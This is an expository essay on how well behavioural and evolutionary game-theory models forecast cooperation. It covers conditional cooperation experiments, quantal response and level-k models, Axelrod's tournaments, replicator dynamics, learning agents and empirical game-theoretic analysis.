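A single defection doesn't show whether a player is selfish or fair-minded but wary, so Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked each subject for a complete plan for responding to the others' possible choices. They adapted the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967.

The subjects played a public goods game, a group social dilemma. Each of four members received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, or 1.6 to the group. A selfish player therefore gives nothing. If all four are selfish, each finishes with 20 tokens, although each would have had 32 if they had all contributed everything.

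Subjects made an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would give. They also filled in a table of how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then determined which member of each group would contribute according to their table, while the other three paid their ordinary contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8, the average was 6, and the fourth member paid the amount in their table for 6. Subjects had reason to take both decisions seriously, since either could affect their earnings. Because they played only once, nobody could gain by building a reputation.

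Of the 44 students who took part in Zurich, 22 were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. Another 13, or about 30%, were free riders who wrote zero in all 21 boxes. Six roughly matched the others' contributions up to 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others went above 10. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. A fixed model with selfish players correctly predicts 13 of the 44 tables.

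Most of the conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others did. Only four matched the others exactly, and fewer than 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not easily explain giving a little less. If the other three players all give the same amount, each extra token the fourth player gives costs that player 0.6 of a token and reduces the lead over the others by one token. The formula therefore predicts that a player whose guilt (β) is above 0.6 will match the others exactly and a player with less guilt will give nothing.

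### How common each type is

The sample of 44 students was very small, but Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, combined more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications and found that the original pattern largely held. Conditional cooperation was the most common plan, free riding was frequent, and hardly anyone gave a substantial fixed amount regardless of what others contributed.

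The shares of conditional cooperators and free riders vary a good deal between samples. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (Schäffer, Král and Kun, 2025) lists the results of about 50 samples. The share of conditional cooperators runs from 34% in an Ethiopian sample to 82% in a German sample of 36 people, with a median of about 56% and half of the samples between roughly 50% and 65%. The share of free riders runs from zero to 36%. Someone using these figures to forecast behaviour in a new population could fairly safely expect conditional cooperators to outnumber free riders, but could easily be wrong about either share by ten percentage points or more.

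The shares also depend on how researchers sort people. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) reports that 551 people in earlier experiments submitted 397 different tables, 381 of which came from one person each. Only two tables were at all common, giving nothing and matching the others token for token, so researchers have to use judgement to group the rest.

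Most researchers count anyone as a conditional cooperator whose contributions rise reliably with other people's, even someone who always gives a third of what the others give. Schäffer and colleagues surveyed 265 people in Hungary and found 80% conditional cooperators and 7% free riders by the usual definitions. They then counted only people who at least match the others as cooperators, and those who consistently give less as free riders. That left 61% cooperators and 24% free riders among the same people. No money was at stake, so the survey may overstate how much people cooperate, but the change in definition alone more than tripled the share of free riders.

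### Forecasting contributions from tables and beliefs

A forecaster can avoid this problem by using each person's table instead of a type. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) did so in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, collecting tables from 140 people in Switzerland, of whom 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% free riders. The same people played ten rounds of the ordinary game, in groups that changed every round, and stated each time how much they expected the others to give.

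Fischbacher and Gächter forecast a person's contribution by looking up the stated belief in that person's table. If someone expected the others to give 8 tokens and the table listed 6 for an average of 8, the forecast was 6. The tables came from a separate experiment, so the researchers could not adjust the motivations afterwards to fit the ten rounds.

Contributions in repeated public goods games usually start well above zero and then fall. The tables help to explain why, since they show that people on average only partly match what others give. Suppose four players each give 80% of the others' average contribution in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens, they give 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth. This group contains no free riders, and Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that contributions can decline without them.

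The forecasts were least accurate for the free riders, who contributed in the early rounds even though their tables were full of zeros. In 2001, too, the 13 free riders made ordinary contributions averaging 2 tokens. Fischbacher and colleagues noted that contributing could be rational for a player who expects the fourth member to respond by giving more. But contributing loses money if the fourth member exactly matches the average of the other three. An extra token raises that average by a third, so the fourth member adds a third of a token, and the first player gets back 0.4 × 4/3, or about 0.53 tokens. Confusion, or a concern that the table did not capture, seems a more likely explanation.

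### Letting the data choose the types

In *Humans Display a Reduced Set of Consistent Behavioral Phenotypes in Dyadic Games*, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues (2016) had 541 volunteers play many two-person games with different values of T, the temptation to defect, and S, the payoff for cooperating alone. Some games were Prisoner's Dilemmas, some were Chicken or Stag Hunt, and in others cooperating was best for everyone. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group people who had made similar choices, without deciding in advance which types to look for.

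It found five groups. About 30% of the volunteers were "envious" and cooperated only where doing so could not leave them with less than their partner. About 20% were "optimists", who chose the action with the highest possible payoff, and 21% were "pessimists", who chose the action whose worst result was least bad. 17% were "trustful" and cooperated almost everywhere, and 12% followed no clear rule.

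Optimists and pessimists both want a high payoff for themselves but differ in how they deal with uncertainty about the other player. In Stag Hunt, an optimist cooperates in the hope of the stag and a pessimist defects. In Chicken, the optimist defects and the pessimist cooperates. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, optimists, pessimists and the envious all defect, so 71% of these people would look like a single selfish type to a researcher who studied only that game.

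### Mistakes and short chains of reasoning

People also make mistakes, and a forecaster who ignores them will misread a slip as generosity. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) built mistakes into the theory in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games*. Their players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the most common version, a player who expects to lose d points by cooperating does so with probability

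1 / (1 + e^(λd)).

λ measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, with equal probability for each option, and at very high values the player almost never makes a mistake. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player also correctly accounts for the other's mistakes.

Suppose two selfish players face payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If each thinks the other cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), so defecting is worth 1 + q more. With λ = 1, the equilibrium satisfies q = 1/(1 + e^(1 + q)), which gives a q of about 23%. With λ = 3, q falls to about 4%. If the temptation payoff drops from 5 to 4, defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other player does, and cooperation at λ = 1 rises to 27%. The model therefore correctly predicts the direction of the change, unlike the selfish model without mistakes.

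However, modellers have to estimate λ from data. A cooperation rate of 23% would also appear if 23% of people always cooperated and nobody made mistakes. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the model can fit any choice frequencies in a single game if the modeller can choose the form of the mistakes freely. A serious test is to estimate λ in some games and then use it to predict choices in others.

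Level-k models drop a different assumption, that each player correctly anticipates the others. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In one guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess at random, their average is 50, so level 1 guesses 33, level 2 guesses 22 and level 3 guesses 15. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone guesses 0. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), first-round guesses clustered around 33 and 22.

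A forecaster can also use level-k reasoning to choose between equilibria. In the earlier example, fair-minded players with envy and guilt of 0.6 cooperate only if they expect at least 80% of the others to do so. A level-1 player who thinks the others choose at random expects 50%, and so defects. A level-2 player expects defection and defects too. A level-k forecaster would therefore predict that these players defect even when 85% of the population is fair-minded, although cooperation is also an equilibrium. This forecast depends heavily on the assumption that level-0 players, who don't think ahead, choose at random. It would change if they cooperated more than 80% of the time.

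### Working back from behaviour to motives

These models start from motivations and derive behaviour. A researcher who wants to measure motivations has to go the other way. *Conditional cooperation* (2023) describes a simple design for this, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other states a reply to each possible move. There are four possible plans. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the altruism and fairness formulas introduced earlier fit them as follows, where w is the weight on the other player's payoff and β is guilt:

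| Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection | Name of the type | Values that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | Conditional cooperator | β above 0.4 |
| Defect | Defect | Selfish | w below 1/4, or β below 0.4 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Altruist | w above 2/3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Mismatcher | w between 1/4 and 2/3 |

A mild altruist would choose the mismatcher's plan, even though it looks perverse. The "selfish" plan fits several motives, so even knowing a player's complete strategy isn't enough to tell what they want.

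Computer scientists meet the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program searches for goals that would explain observed behaviour. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) point out in *Computational Rationalization* that many goals can explain the same behaviour. For example, any action is consistent with valuing every outcome equally, because an agent with that goal has no reason to prefer one action to another.

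Their method for games has four steps.

1. The researcher describes each outcome by features the players might care about. For drivers choosing among shared roads, these might be travel time, distance and the number of intersections.
2. The model treats a player's motivation as a set of unknown weights on those features.
3. For any set of weights, the program calculates regret, meaning how much a player could have gained by switching to a different action.
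4. The program looks for predicted behaviour that has no more regret than the observed behaviour under any possible weights. Many predictions usually qualify, and it picks the one with the most randomness, so as to assume as little as possible.

Waugh and colleagues can therefore make a forecast without deciding which motive is the true one. They can also forecast behaviour in a new game with the same features, and they tried their approach on simulated route choices and on hotel chains' decisions to enter markets in Texas. The basic model can be used to infer what a group wants from its behaviour, but it gives all players the same weights, so the researcher has to add separate weights if the members want different things.

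Experimenters can also change the game until two explanations predict different choices. For example, many people who appear to be conditional cooperators may copy the others because they don't understand the payoffs. Schäffer and colleagues cite several experiments in which people contributed even though their partners were computers that chose at random and could not benefit from the money.

Fallucchi and colleagues tested this by having the same people fill in tables for four games. In one of the new games, contributing 7 tokens earned a player the most, whatever the others gave. If the others gave 2 tokens each, a player who also gave 2 earned 75 pence less than by giving 7, and each of the other three earned £2 less. Most of the people who matched the others token for token in the standard game stopped where this would have hurt everyone and resumed where it helped the group.

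That is good evidence that the strict matchers, about a quarter of the participants, were not confused. Fallucchi and colleagues think it is also evidence against Fehr and Schmidt's account and for a social norm of doing one's share when this benefits the group. A forecaster who had fitted guilt parameters to the standard game alone could not have known that.

### Tests on new games and new players

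The largest body of evidence on forecasting comes from Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each round has a fixed chance of being followed by another. Under the folk theorem, such games can have a vast number of equilibria. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools data from many experiments on how people actually play them. Cooperation was more common where it could be an equilibrium, but that alone did not make most people cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was a good choice even for a player who seriously doubted that the partner would cooperate.

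One can calculate how much a player can doubt that a partner will cooperate and still do better by cooperating. Suppose a selfish player with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 must choose between defecting in every round and cooperating until the other defects, and thinks the partner is following one of these two plans. Let δ be the chance of another round. Against a cooperative partner, cooperating earns (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) more points in total than defecting. Against a constant defector, it earns 1 point less.

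| Chance of another round | Confidence in the partner needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | About 6% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in all four rows, but Dal Bó and Fréchette's finding implies that it should be common only towards the bottom of the table. The payoffs and the chance of continuing therefore largely determine which equilibrium the players reach, which the theory leaves open.

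This success supports measuring motivations less than it may seem to, because the calculation assumes that everyone is selfish. *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) compared people's play in a repeated dilemma with how much money they gave away in a separate task. Generous people cooperated more when cooperation could not be an equilibrium for selfish players, but generosity made no clear difference when it could. Measured motivations are probably most useful in one-off encounters and short relationships, where self-interest gives people no reason to cooperate.

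In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) tested how well a simple learning model forecasts cooperation. They used data from experiments in which each person played a series of repeated games with different partners. Their model has a simple learning rule, a procedure by which an agent changes its behaviour in response to experience. Experience and the payoffs affect only a player's first move in each new game, and every later move depends only on what happened in the previous round. They simulated groups of such players and compared the resulting cooperation rates with data not used to fit the model. The model predicted cooperation rates at least as well as models with more parameters and machine-learning algorithms that are harder to interpret. It also forecasts how cooperation changes when an experiment has more games, which a model of fixed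 behaviour can't do.

*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu et al., 2025) covered a much wider range of situations, with over 90,000 decisions from more than 2,400 computer-generated games that people played without prior experience. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted choices more accurately than the leading behavioural theories, including quantal response and level-k models, which shows that the theories did not capture all the regularities in people's choices. Zhu and colleagues then altered the network to make it interpretable, and concluded that people's ability to find the best reply and to reason about what others will do depends on how complex the game is.

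That result supports forecasting but weakens the case for a short list of fixed traits. If λ and the level of reasoning change with the complexity of the game, a value measured in one game may be wrong in the next. The network also needed data on a very large number of decisions in games of the same general form, and such data seldom exist for a new law or market.

### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's numbers

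In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula and suggested how common each of its parameter values was in the population. They put guilt (β) at 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the remaining 40%, and gave a similar list for envy. They based these figures on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. They then used the same figures to explain behaviour in other games.

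Binmore and Shaked (2010) attacked this procedure in *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* They argued that the ultimatum game data do not determine the figures. They also argued that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen figures that suited the results they wanted to explain and had changed them in later papers.

Arithmetic supports the first criticism. A proposer who gives away one more dollar loses a dollar and reduces the lead over the other player by two, so the formula predicts an equal split if β is above 0.5 and the smallest acceptable offer if it is below. Offers in the ultimatum game therefore can't distinguish a β of 0.55 from one of 0.6 or 0.9. The model's forecast for the public goods game described above depends on such differences, because a player with β = 0.55 never contributes and a player with β = 0.65 will match the others.

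In their reply, Fehr and Schmidt treated the figures as a rough calibration and defended the model by its qualitative predictions. This is a reasonable defence of the formula, but in making it they conceded that the numbers should not be relied on heavily. Binmore and Shaked were still right that choosing β to fit a known result is not the same as forecasting it.

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) ran a cleaner test in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*. They measured each person's envy and guilt, then observed the same people in other games, including a public goods game and a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. The formula predicted the behaviour of the group as a whole but was less accurate for individuals.

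### Whether people keep their type

The formula could fail for individuals because their motivations change from game to game. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, had 138 people in the United States play eight versions of the dilemma with different payoffs. Only 26% gave the same pair of replies (one to cooperation, one to defection) as second player in all eight games. Half of these people were conditional cooperators and half were free riders. Gächter and colleagues warn against carrying labels such as "free rider" from one game to another.

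However, a person's label can change without their motivation changing. The guilt needed to cooperate with a cooperator, (T − R)/(T − S), lies between 0.17 and 0.24 in the four games where the temptation was 600 points, and between 0.38 and 0.48 in the four where it was 800. Someone with a constant guilt of 0.3 would be a conditional cooperator in the first four games and a free rider in the others. People did become less cooperative when defecting gained them more, and more cooperative when defecting would have hurt the other player more, as the formula predicts. The formula could have failed this test, because a person with constant guilt can produce only nine of the 256 possible patterns of reply to cooperation across the eight games.

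This reply doesn't work when people change their plans while the payoffs stay the same. Gächter and colleagues review several studies of whether people do this, and the results are mixed. In one by Volk and colleagues, half of the subjects chose the same strategy three times over five months. In another by Muller and colleagues, only 37% chose the same strategy in five successive games. But of those who had cooperated conditionally in any of the first four games, 69% did so in the fifth, while Schäffer and colleagues list the share of conditional cooperators in that study as 38%. Knowing a person's past choices therefore improved the forecast a good deal.

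Other studies found that conditional cooperation itself declines with repetition. *The stability of conditional cooperation* concludes that changing beliefs can't fully explain why cooperation falls. If so, a forecast that combines updated beliefs with a table filled in at the start will tend to overestimate cooperation in later rounds.

Measured types carry over between some situations. Gächter and colleagues cite two studies in which people who cooperated conditionally in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma also did so in a public goods game. Types carry over less well to other kinds of behaviour. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) classified people first and then observed them in a public goods game. The free riders did not leave punishment to others, although a selfish player in a one-shot game has no reason to pay for it. The table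 of contributions used to classify these people had measured how they contribute, which is narrower than what they want.

### Good averages and single groups

A forecast can be accurate on average and still be of little use to someone dealing with one group. If 30% of a population are free riders and people are randomly assigned to groups of four, about 24% of the groups contain no free rider, 41% contain one and 35% contain two or more. These groups will behave quite differently, and a forecaster who knows the exact mix of types in the population still can't tell from it which kind of group they are dealing with.

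Measuring the members first, as Fischbacher and Gächter did, helps, but individual measurements are noisy. Suppose four people have all cooperated conditionally before, and each has a 69% chance of doing so again, as in Muller's study. If they change their plans independently, all four will cooperate conditionally only 23% of the time. But across a hundred such groups, the share of people who cooperate conditionally will nearly always be within five percentage points of 69%.

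Independent errors cancel out in a large sample of people who each decide once, but they may not when people respond to each other. If one member of a group gives nothing in the second round, perhaps by mistake, the conditional cooperators give less in the third, and each then sees the others giving less. One early slip can therefore lead two groups with identical tables to end up giving very different amounts. To find out how often this happens, a forecaster has to follow the groups round by round.

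## The view that mixed populations must be simulated

Following many groups round by round is too much work by hand, so some researchers simulate the population on a computer. They argue that simulation is unavoidable when agents differ, because an agent's payoff depends on whom it meets, its success affects whether others copy it, and the copying changes whom everyone meets next. A list of the types present at the start doesn't capture these effects.

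These models focus more on what agents do than on what they want. In the simplest ones, a strategy spreads when it scores higher than the others, whatever the motivation behind it. An altruist and a selfish player seeking future favours count as the same agent if they make the same moves.

### One step of the replicator equation

The usual starting point is the replicator equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. Let x be the share of the population using a strategy, f the average payoff of that strategy, and F the average payoff of the whole population. One generation later, the share is

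new x = x · f / F.

If generations are very short, this becomes a rate of change, dx/dt = x(f − F). Strategies that earn more than average become more common, either because successful agents have more offspring or because others imitate them.

Suppose agents meet at random and play ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some always cooperate, some always defect and some play tit-for-tat. Each entry below is the total that the row strategy earns against the column strategy.

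| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

If a third of the population uses each strategy, a strategy's average payoff is the average of its row, and the population's average payoff is about 22.6.

| | Share now | Average payoff | Share after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
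| Always cooperate | 33.3% | 20 | 29.6% |
| Always defect | 33.3% | 24.7 | 36.5% |
| Tit-for-tat | 33.3% | 23 | 34.0% |

Extrapolating from the first step, when defectors are ahead, would wrongly predict that they take over. They grow for three more generations, to 41% of the population, but their lead depends on unconditional cooperators, whose share is shrinking, and they do badly against tit-for-tat. After 17 generations, defectors make up less than 2% of the population. The population settles at about 86% tit-for-tat and 14% unconditional cooperators, and everyone cooperates.

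Other starting mixtures with the same share of defectors can end quite differently:

| Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 33% | 10% | Defectors rise to 93%, then die out |
| 58% | 33% | 9% | Defectors take over completely |

In both cases the defectors first exploit the unconditional cooperators almost to extinction. The outcome then depends on how many tit-for-tat players are left. In a population of only defectors and tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat earns more than defection if its share is above 1/17, or about 5.9%. Its share stays just above that level in the first population and falls just below it in the second.

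Tit-for-tat can spread in the second population if agents meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. Suppose each agent meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. A rare tit-for-tat player among defectors then earns 30r + 9(1 − r), which exceeds the defectors' 10 if r is above 1/21. An r of about 5% is therefore enough for tit-for-tat to spread from any starting share.

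This is good evidence that the starting shares alone don't determine the outcome, but weaker evidence that a forecaster always needs precise shares. With a third of the population defecting, cooperation wins whenever tit-for-tat starts above roughly 9%, so a rough estimate is enough unless it falls near that threshold.

### Axelrod's tournaments and the field of entrants

The three strategies here were chosen for convenience, but around 1980 Axelrod invited researchers to submit their own as programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each program would play every other. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, each match in the first tournament lasted 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to make the scores more reliable. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, beat the other 13 entries. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63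 entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

Axelrod concluded that a good strategy is never the first to defect, retaliates, forgives, doesn't try to outscore its opponent and is easy to understand. The second set of entrants knew what had won the first time, and many of them wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated with it. Many readers still took tit-for-tat to be the best way to play in general.

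Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving 1980s code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the time. Otto Borufsen's strategy, a more elaborate variant of tit-for-tat that is also designed to break long cycles of retaliation, won 31%. Axelrod's published result was a single draw from this distribution, so Borufsen's strategy could well have won instead and become the famous one.

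They then changed the field. The results for tit-for-tat were:

| Field | Result for tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| The 63 original entries | Wins about 63% of reruns |
| One more strategy from a modern library | Wins 85% of the possible fields |
| Three more strategies | Wins 61% |
| Four more strategies | Wins 75% |
| All 272 strategies | Finishes outside the top 16 |

Most of the top strategies in the largest field were trained by computer, and they did well partly by exploiting weak opponents. Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries and finished 16th. When Knight and colleagues randomly flipped just 1% of moves in the original field, the cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program finished only tenth, but ahead of tit-for-tat.

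*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) ran thousands of tournaments, each with a random selection of 3 to 195 strategies. No single strategy did well in all of them. Strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the field as a whole, which a designer can't arrange without knowing the field. So a forecaster can't name the winner from the rules of the game alone, but often can if they also know the entrants. Axelrod, for example, predicted almost all the variation in scores in his second tournament from how each program did against just five of the others.

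### García and van Veelen's result

A tournament has a fixed list of entrants, but in nature or a market someone can always try a new strategy. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) ask whether any strategy can permanently hold its position against all newcomers. They study games with no known last round. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the game lasts ten rounds on average and the expected totals are the same as in the ten-round table above.

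A lone defector can't invade a population that consists entirely of tit-for-tat players, because it would earn 14 while everyone else earns 30. An unconditional cooperator would also earn 30, because nobody in this population defects first. Selection therefore doesn't favour or remove unconditional cooperators, and their share, c, can drift up or down by chance. A defector earns 14 + 36c, so defectors can invade once c exceeds 4/9 and their payoff rises above 30.

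García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, because a harmless newcomer makes it possible for a strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. Cooperation can return in a similar way. Among players that always defect, one that defects first and then copies its opponent earns exactly as much as the rest. Once such players make up about 10% of the population, a newcomer that cooperates twice before it starts copying can earn more than the players that always defect.

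They proved in earlier work that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game has a way out of this kind, if the players are patient enough and no strategy is ruled out in advance. The proof covers every possible strategy, including ones no computer could run, so greater intelligence doesn't help. In their simulations, small programs played each other, reproduced according to their scores and occasionally mutated. Populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves away from equilibrium in populations of over 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

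*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) adds that tit-for-tat may be even less secure than this, because watching the other player takes effort. Unconditional cooperators save that effort, so they would have an advantage over tit-for-tat and could spread without relying on chance.

However, the proof assumes that players carry out their moves perfectly. Robert Boyd showed in 1989 that occasional mistakes can make some strategies stable, including constant defection and a modified tit-for-tat. Mistakes reveal differences between strategies that would otherwise behave identically, so fewer new strategies can spread by chance. Cycles can still persist, though. García and van Veelen cite Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations, in which players made mistakes and cooperation still collapsed and recovered.

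Their result rules out a permanent winner, but some forecasts are still possible. A long simulation can estimate how much of the time a population cooperates, even if nobody can say whether it will be cooperating in its 50,000th generation. García and van Veelen warn that this estimate depends on which new strategies tend to appear, and that modellers often make an assumption about this for convenience.

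### Learners with different moral rewards

In these models agents change by copying or inheriting a strategy. Agents can also learn from their own experience, which lets modellers give each one its own motivation. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more reward.

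Their agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Nine types of agent received different rewards for the same game:

| Type | Reward after each game |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum |
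| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Anti-utilitarian | Minus the sum of both payoffs |
| Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Inequality | The gap between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Aggression | 5 for defecting, otherwise 0 |

Each of the nine populations had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw what the others had done last, chose a partner and played one game. Tennant and colleagues ran each population 20 times and averaged the results.

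Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, where most agents were utilitarian or kind. It was lowest where most were anti-utilitarian, since mutual defection gives the smallest total payoff. Populations of mostly equality agents cooperated less than those with other well-meaning majorities, because mutual defection is just as equal as mutual cooperation.

In the population with a deontological majority, the deontological agents learned to cooperate almost all the time, but the population's cooperation rate was only about 60%, because they kept choosing aggressive and anti-utilitarian partners who exploited them. They ended up with the lowest payoffs of any type. Their rewards slightly favored choosing partners who defected. A deontological agent loses points only by defecting against a partner that has just cooperated, but all the agents made a random move 5% of the time, and half of those moves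 were defections. The agent therefore loses an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 points per game with a cooperative partner, and nothing with one that has just defected. Its reward doesn't include its own payoff, so nothing outweighs this small difference.

This is a good reason to run simulations, though perhaps it doesn't show that they are unavoidable. Somebody could have done the two-line calculation beforehand, but it's easy to overlook if one thinks of the agents as "norm-followers" and expects them to seek each other out.

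The behavior of selfish agents is harder to derive. They defected nearly all the time in most populations, but cooperated close to 40% of the time where equality agents were the majority. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents, who cooperated at about the same rate. That can't be the whole explanation, because defection is still a selfish agent's dominant strategy in a single game. The incentive to cooperate must come from how partners respond later or how agents choose partners.

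In the population with a kind majority, cooperation reached a high level early, fell to about 60% around episode 9,000 and then recovered. Researchers who ran a shorter simulation could have concluded that kindness was failing.

Mathematics can sometimes replace this kind of simulation. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) studies a simpler population of learners and proves that choosing partners leads to cooperation only if the agents' behaviour varies to begin with, since otherwise no partner is better than another.

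### Building a game from simulations

Simulation shows what particular agents do, but it doesn't show whether any of them would gain by doing something else. Empirical game-theoretic analysis combines simulation with the search for equilibria. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey two decades of work on it. The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Choose a few candidate strategies.
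2. Simulate the match-ups between them many times.
3. Average the payoffs from each match-up and enter them in a table.
4. Solve the table for an equilibrium, or apply the replicator equation to it.
5. Look for a new strategy that does better against that equilibrium, often by training a learning program against it.
6. Add the new strategy and repeat, until the search finds nothing better.

Researchers have used the loop for auctions, poker and computer security. It helped explain why the entrants in a 2003 trading competition had driven each other into ruinous price cutting. The method can also handle agents with different motivations. The modeller puts them into separate roles and scores each role by its own standard, which makes the table larger.

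The loop can give a wrong answer if it stops too early, as the ten-round dilemma shows. With the three original strategies, tit-for-tat against itself is an equilibrium that gives each player 30 points. The search in step 5 would then find a strategy that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, which scores 32 against tit-for-tat. Further passes follow the usual backward induction, each adding a strategy that starts defecting one round earlier. After nine such additions, constant defection is the only equilibrium left. A researcher who stopped after the first pass would have reported full cooperation, although any player could have gained two points by switching to a strategy missing from the table.

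A difference of two points in 30 may seem small, and theorists would call full cooperation an approximate equilibrium. The table doesn't show whether real agents would find and use the missing strategy.

Chance is another source of error. Suppose one strategy earns half a point more than another on average, and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 runs of each, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.7, so the worse strategy could easily score higher in the table. With 10,000 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.07. Every cell of the table needs that many runs, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of strategies.

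Wellman and colleagues also point out that the simulator is a model of the real situation, and more runs can't correct a mistake in it. It is also hard to judge how well the loop is working. In *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) found that comparisons between ways of adding strategies are sensitive to how the researcher measures success.

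### When the simulation is right for the wrong reason

The most serious problem with this view is that some set of behavioural rules will produce almost any outcome, which is why Wellman and colleagues call agent-based modelling on its own "too flexible". A modeller who already knows the outcome can adjust the rules until the simulation produces it, just as one can choose a motivation to fit a single round of play after seeing it.

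Suppose a simulation reproduces a cooperation rate of 60%. In one population with that rate, 60% of pairs cooperate fully and both players defect in the rest. In another, 20% of pairs cooperate fully and one player exploits the other in the remaining 80%. The simulation could match the rate but get the relationships wrong, which would make it a poor guide to what to change. Letting people avoid partners who exploit them might help a great deal in the second population but not in the first, where no one is exploited.

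The rule for updating behaviour can matter as much as the strategies. In the population with a third of each strategy, the replicator equation led to full cooperation. Suppose instead that in each generation, a tenth of the agents who aren't using the most successful strategy switch to it. Defectors earn the most at first. Unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players then shrink at the same rate, so defectors always have as many unconditional cooperators to exploit as tit-for-tat players who retaliate, and they keep earning the most until nobody cooperates. Agents copy success under both rules, and we can't tell from the payoffs or the starting shares which rule is correct.

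In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), a population of learning agents was bound to end in constant defection if they all learned at the same speed, but moved towards tit-for-tat if their speeds varied. Few forecasters would think to measure how fast people learn before predicting whether they will cooperate.

### Testing a simulation

Modellers have three main replies. The first is sensitivity analysis, in which they vary the assumptions and see whether the result changes. Knight and colleagues did this for Axelrod's tournament by varying the random numbers, the entrants and the error rate. They also found a bug in the program that had come second in 1980. With the bug fixed, the program came twelfth, though nobody knows whether the bug affected the original tournament. Sensitivity analysis can show that a conclusion is fragile, but it can't reveal a mistaken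 assumption that every version of the model shares.

Calibration means setting the model's unknown values, such as the learning speed or the error rate, so that its output matches observed behaviour. This stops the modeller from picking convenient numbers. However, different sets of values often fit equally well, especially if the only target is an average. Matching several measures at once, such as the cooperation rate, the share of exploited players and the change over time, rules out more of these sets.

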